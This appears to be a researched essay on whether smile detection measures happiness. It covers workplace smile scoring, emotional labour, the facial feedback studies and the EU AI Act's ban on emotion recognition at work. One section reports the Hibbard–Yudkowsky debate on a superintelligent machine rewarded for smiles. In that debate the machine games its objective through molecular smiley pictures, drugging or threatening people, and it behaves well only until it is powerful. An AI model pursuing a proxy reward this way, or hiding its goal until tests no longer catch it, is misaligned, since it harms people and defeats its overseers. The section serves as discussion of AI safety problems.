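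Cameras may miss people's worst moments. Suppose a woman is awake for 17 hours and feels 70 out of 100 except during a migraine, when she feels 5 and lies in the dark without her phone. Her true average for the day is about 62 if the migraine lasts two hours and about 51 if it lasts five. An average based only on the times when she used her phone would be 70 in both cases. Illness, grief and exhaustion all tend to keep people away from cameras, so the error would be largest for the people whose wellbeing is lowest.

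### A study that could settle the question

The missing evidence is a long record of smiles and self-reports from the same people. A good study might recruit 600 adults from several countries, including some with depression, and follow them for six months. Their phones would record short clips, as in Google's study, and prompt them roughly six times a day to report how good or bad they felt, who they were with and what they were doing. Researchers would use only clips from the minutes before each prompt, so that the prompt could not change the person's expression.

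As in Google's study, participants should not know that their smiles are the focus, so the researchers could ask for consent to many measurements at once, including facial expression. Each evening, participants would reconstruct their day so that the researchers could see how they had felt when the camera was off. Every month, they would rate their life satisfaction and sense of purpose.

The first analysis would test, for each person separately, whether they smiled more when they felt better. Six reports a day for four weeks give 168 paired measurements of smiling and feeling, enough to estimate one person's correlation to within about 0.15 if the reports are independent. The researchers should publish the spread of these correlations as well as their average. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 people in which the link between mood and the stress hormone cortisol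 varied greatly from person to person, even though mood disorders are associated with higher cortisol on average. A smile index could similarly work well for half its users and badly for the rest.

Researchers would then repeat the analysis with controls for whether the person was with others, their activity, the time of day and the day of the week. Both versions matter because controlling for company removes part of a real signal if company makes someone happy and the happiness makes them smile. Without that control, though, the index could pass the test just by detecting company, and it would then fail when a person started working from home.

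The study should also test monthly averages directly, because they could track wellbeing even if single smiles are only weakly linked to feelings. For each participant, the researchers would compare the month-to-month change in the smile index with the change in average reported mood, and separately with the changes in life satisfaction and purpose. They would use the same version of the detector throughout and, with permission, save the clips to check how a newer version would have scored them.

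The last step is to test the model on people and months not used to build it. The researchers could build the model on the first three months of data from 400 participants, then test it on the same people's next three months and on the other 200 participants. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on simple information that needs no camera, such as the day of the week, the hours spent in company and, for people with earlier reports, their own usual mood. In the meditation-app trial, facial measurements added almost nothing to predictions based on participants' own usual scores.

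A smile index would be a useful measure of momentary affect if it predicted changes in reported mood, for new people in later months, better than the calendar and a record of who people were with. Calling it a measure of wellbeing would require the same result for life satisfaction and purpose. If smile scores added nothing to predictions based on the calendar and people's company, taking more photographs would not help.

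## What happens when smile scores are used on people

A shop assistant whose employer scores her smiles knows she is being scored and has a reason to raise the score, unlike the participants in Google's smartphone study.

### Offices, supermarkets and railway stations

In 2020 a Chinese subsidiary of Canon installed cameras that let people into the office only if they smiled. This "smiley face access control" is one of the system's five functions, according to Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera! (Or you can't get into the Canon offices)*. Canon hoped smiling would help everyone "relax and get healthy" and make the office more pleasant and efficient, according to Canon News' *Canon using camera smile AI for work access*.

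A spokesperson for the subsidiary told the Financial Times that most people are too shy to smile, and that once they get used to smiling they keep doing it without the system. iDrop News' *Happy Now?* repeats this explanation and also reports that a worker in China complained online that companies were manipulating people's emotions as well as their time. According to Futurism, Srnicek, a researcher at King's College London, told the Financial Times that such technologies strengthen management instead of replacing workers.

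In July 2024, the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon began using software in 240 shops to score its employees' smiles. The Star (2024) reports that Aeon wanted to assess and standardise smiles, and that the software uses more than 450 elements, including facial expressions and the volume and tone of greetings. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* says that employees get a score out of 100 and feedback as they practise. The system also has game-like features that encourage them to beat their scores.

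Aeon first tried the system on about 3,400 staff in eight shops. NDTV reports that Aeon found their service attitude improved by up to 1.6 times over three months. "Up to" suggests that this was the best result, not the average. If Aeon measured the improvement with the same software, the figure may only mean that staff learned how to score well. One critic on social media called forcing workers to smile to a standard "another form of customer harassment".

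Aeon wants customers to get a friendly greeting, and its employees' smiles don't need to be sincere for that. A score could be a fair measure of how friendly a greeting looks and sounds, but a manager would be wrong to take it as a sign of how happy the staff are.

*UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024), by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, describes trials of AI software with security cameras that photographed passengers at eight British railway stations. The group obtained documents about the trials. Network Rail, which runs much of Britain's rail infrastructure, wanted to use AI against problems such as trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. According to The Press and Journal, it also wrote that data on passengers could help it "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

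Accounts conflict on whether the software analysed emotions. Network Rail told the PA news agency that it sent pictures to Amazon's Rekognition to record details such as age range and gender, but that no emotion analysis took place. It added that this part of the programme had ended, as The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* reports. But according to Security Today, the head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, told WIRED that emotion recognition was discontinued during the tests, which implies that it had been switched on.

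Big Brother Watch called emotion recognition "discredited" and objected to its use on commuters who did not know about it. The technology would also have been a poor measure of satisfaction with the railway, because a woman who walks through the ticket barrier smiling at a message from her sister may be angry about her train.

Reports from 2026 mostly concern behaviour other than smiling, or possible future products. Burger King announced a chatbot called Patty that runs in cashiers' headsets and tracks whether they say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites patent records showing that many technology companies are interested in collecting data on workers' emotions. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) reports that Microsoft,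 Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have applied for patents on technology that analyses voices, gestures and faces. Companies often patent things they never sell, so these applications do not show that the technology is in use.

### When the score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Smile scores are especially vulnerable to this because most people can smile whenever they like.

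Canon's door is an extreme case. It admits only people who smile, so a smile index based on its photographs would be the same after a round of redundancies as after a party.

A score that affects pay or promotion would lose its link to mood more gradually. Suppose differences in mood among a shop's staff move their average smile scores by 5 points, and unrelated differences, such as mouth shape, also move them by 5 points. The scores then correlate with mood at 5 ÷ √(5² + 5²), or 0.71. The shop then introduces a bonus for smiling, and some staff try much harder than others to earn it, which moves the scores by a further 15 points. If effort is unrelated to mood, the correlation falls to 5 ÷ √(5² + 5² + 15²), or 0.30.

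But effort probably does depend on mood. A cheerful assistant may reach the target without thinking about it, while a colleague going through a divorce has to force every smile. If the unhappiest people try hardest, the correlation could drop to zero or become negative.

People can fake Duchenne smiles fairly easily, so checking for raised cheeks would not solve the problem. Software that analyses how a smile develops over time might catch more fakes, as it did with frustrated smiles in the laboratory. But a system that gives staff instant feedback, as Aeon's does, lets them practise until they pass.

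The imaginary phone app is less exposed to this problem because its owner has no boss to please, but someone who sees a happiness score of 0.31 may still start smiling at the phone to raise the score. InternetUA describes a similar risk at work, where people may watch their own expressions so that an algorithm rates them well, leaving less attention for their jobs.

### The costs of smiling on demand

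In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings and expressions as part of a job. Researchers distinguish surface acting from deep acting. A flight attendant who dislikes a passenger is surface acting if she just puts on a smile, and deep acting if she tries to change how she feels, perhaps by reminding herself that the passenger is afraid of flying.

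Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) combined 95 studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*. Surface acting and feeling something other than what the job requires both correlated with signs of poor wellbeing, such as exhaustion, at between 0.39 and 0.48. Deep acting was only weakly linked to poor wellbeing, and it went with more satisfied customers.

These correlations do not show which came first. A nurse may have to fake more smiles because she is exhausted. *A Multilevel Field Investigation of Emotional Labor, Affect, Work Withdrawal, and Gender* (Scott and Barnes, 2011) followed bus drivers for two weeks and compared each driver's days with that driver's other days. Drivers' moods were worse on days when they did more surface acting. The link therefore does not come only from unhappy people faking more in general, but a bad day could still cause both the worse mood and the extra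 acting.

*Display Rules Versus Display Autonomy* (Goldberg and Grandey, 2007) gives better evidence that the requirement itself does harm. Participants in the experiment took three calls in a simulated call centre. The researchers told some of them to be enthusiastic and hide their frustration, and let the others express themselves as they wished. Those told to be enthusiastic reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more mistakes on the order form. The callers could not see the participants' faces, and the session was short, so the experiment doesn't show how much a smile requirement would harm a supermarket cashier over a year.

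A smile detector gives surface and deep acting the same score if the smiles look the same. If a shop raises its smile index mainly by getting staff to fake more smiles, their wellbeing could fall.

### Whether smiling makes people happier

A company could reply that smiling itself improves people's mood, as Canon apparently hoped, an idea psychologists call the facial feedback hypothesis. In a famous 1988 experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the mouth into something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips did. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and did not find the effect.

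Coles, March and colleagues (2022) then brought together supporters and critics of the hypothesis for *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration*, which tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some participants copied a photographed smile, some followed instructions to raise their cheeks and the corners of their lips, and some held a pen between their teeth. Each participant also did a version of the task that produced a neutral face. About half saw pleasant pictures during the tasks, and the rest looked at a blank screen.

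On average, people rated themselves about 0.3 points happier on a seven-point scale after posing a smile than after posing a neutral face. The difference was about 0.5 points for those who copied a photograph and 0.4 for those who followed instructions, but close to zero for those who held a pen in their mouths. Posing a smile raised happiness even when people saw no pleasant pictures, so it seems to create happy feelings as well as strengthen them.

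This is good evidence that the effect is real, because sceptics helped to design the study and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. They also told participants a cover story about mathematical performance, and added unrelated movements and sums to make it convincing. However, someone who has just copied a smiling face might still guess why a researcher is asking about happiness. The pen task, which hides the purpose best, was the only task with no clear effect.

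The effect is also far too small to make the smile score a good measure of happiness. A rise of 0.3 points is 5% of the scale's range. If an employee goes from a blank face to a broad smile, a detector's score may rise from nearly 0 to nearly 100, while her happiness might rise by only about 5% of the range.

Participants had chosen to join the study and held each expression for only about five seconds, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of smiling for an eight-hour shift because a supervisor requires it. Research on surface acting is closer to that situation and suggests the opposite effect.

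### Smiles as the goal of a powerful machine

A machine whose goal is to make people smile could exploit the score much more thoroughly than a shop assistant could. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a goal of this kind in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001). Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into much more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Hibbard also wanted the machines to learn to predict people's future happiness and to value that as well.

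Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a machine trained to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people may also give a high score to a very small picture of a smile. A sufficiently powerful machine could produce far more such pictures than there could ever be happy people. Yudkowsky asked whether it might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

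Tests might not reveal the problem in time. As long as the machine is weak, the easiest way for it to get smiles is to do things people like, so it will appear to have the right goal. It would behave differently only once it was powerful enough to get a high score in some other way.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine, they will also be able to build software that recognises human expressions better than people do. People can tell molecular smiley faces from human smiles, so he expected this software to do so too. Yudkowsky quoted the reply in *Magical Categories* (2008) and answered that many different rules can fit the same training examples. Software that follows the wrong rule could classify every ordinary face correctly and still misclassify things that did not exist when engineers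 trained it.

Hibbard's reply works against the specific example, because engineers could show the software millions of drawings, dolls and masks labelled "not a happy person". But a powerful machine could still give real people a drug that makes them smile, or threaten anyone who doesn't. A more accurate smile detector would not help, because those people really would be smiling. The error is in inferring happiness from a smile, as it is when a miserable cashier gets a perfect score.

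In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard later argued that a machine should use its observations to build a model of the world, then judge outcomes by that model instead of by the observations. A machine designed this way would gain nothing by tampering with its own camera. But it would still need a correct account of how people's faces relate to their feelings, which psychologists do not yet have.

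### Why Microsoft withdrew its smile attribute

Microsoft withdrew emotion and smile attributes from its face service because of concerns about both the science and its uses. In its 2022 notice, the company said its work with researchers on emotion classification had raised questions about privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the inability to generalise the link between expressions and feelings across regions, groups of people and uses. It added that customers could misuse software that predicts sensitive attributes by stereotyping people, discriminating against them or unfairly denying them services.

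The scientific reasons apply much more to inferring emotions than to detecting smiles. People broadly agree on what a smile looks like, and a detector can find one without any theory of feelings. Microsoft's decision to withdraw the smile attribute too therefore makes more sense as a precaution against misuse. But the company kept these capabilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

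### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using such systems for these purposes.

The lawmakers gave two main reasons. They doubted the science, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of Barrett and colleagues' four tests. They also thought workers and students were in a weak position to refuse.

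The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They give the clearest account of what the ban covers, though they are not binding and courts have the final say on what the Act means. Under the guidelines, detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition unless the system also concludes that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore track how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. Employers also may not use software that infers from the lack of a smile that someone is angry with customers.

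The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, posture or way of typing. It doesn't cover software that infers mood from the words of an email. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so the ban protects job applicants, contractors and volunteers, and applies to video calls as well as offices.

Both exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic uses require an approved medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Software may help an autistic employee recognise colleagues' emotions, but an employer may not use emotion recognition to monitor general wellbeing, stress or job satisfaction, or even to detect burnout and depression. Software that detects tiredness in drivers is allowed without either exception because the Act counts fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

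The Commission also allows emotion recognition purely for personal training, if the results are not shared with human resources staff and cannot affect a person's assessment or promotion. For example, a call centre could use it to help employees practise difficult conversations.

### An employee happiness dashboard

Suppose a company in Dublin scores its employees' smiles during video calls and shows managers a weekly average for each team under the heading "happiness". This is almost certainly illegal under the EU AI Act, which bans using software to infer emotions from people's faces at work except for medical or safety reasons. Measuring wellbeing does not count as either, and the Act has no exception for employees who consent.

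Averaging the scores by team would probably not take the dashboard outside the ban, because it scores each person's face first. The Commission says that a crowd-control system can fall outside the ban if it analyses the general noise and mood of a place without inferring any individual's emotions. It says that systems that count angry faces in a crowd may infer individuals' emotions, but that they normally fall outside the ban because they are not typically used in workplaces or schools.

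The company could change the heading to "smiles per hour". The score would then resemble the broadcaster's count of its newsreaders' smiles, and it might be lawful if managers only wanted to know how staff appeared to clients. If they still used it to judge morale, the new heading would probably make no difference, because the ban covers smile detection that serves to infer emotions. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the software only counts smiles and a manager privately decides that a team looks unhappy, because the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions and here a person has made the inference.

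The legal distinction between detecting a smile and inferring an emotion does not always reflect how much a system burdens workers. Canon's door only checks for a smile, so a similar door in Europe might not count as emotion recognition, even though employees would have to smile to get to their desks. Aeon's scoring could also fall outside the ban if it measured only how a greeting looked and sounded. Both would still have to comply with data protection law, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour.

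The ban would not cover someone who used the phone app privately, even if the app inferred happiness. It would probably apply if an employer required the person to use it. The Commission makes the same distinction for an online language-learning app that reads emotions, which is allowed in general but banned if a school makes its students use it. A shop in the EU could use emotion recognition on its customers but not on its cashiers. It would have to tell the customers and follow the high-risk rules once they apply.

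### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are responsible for enforcing it, but many countries were slow to appoint them. The deadline was August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed the status of appointments as clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six.

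Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections of banned AI practices in September 2026, as it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed many of its requirements, but not this ban. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer prohibitions already in force. The new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern child sexual abuse material and AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent.

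The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. The rules for these systems, such as those on documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026 but have been delayed until 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are being exposed to emotion recognition was not delayed, and has applied since 2 August 2026.

California may do something similar. Its legislature passed a bill in August 2026 that would prohibit employers from using AI to monitor an individual employee's emotional state, except for tools that ensure safety, according to HR Dive.
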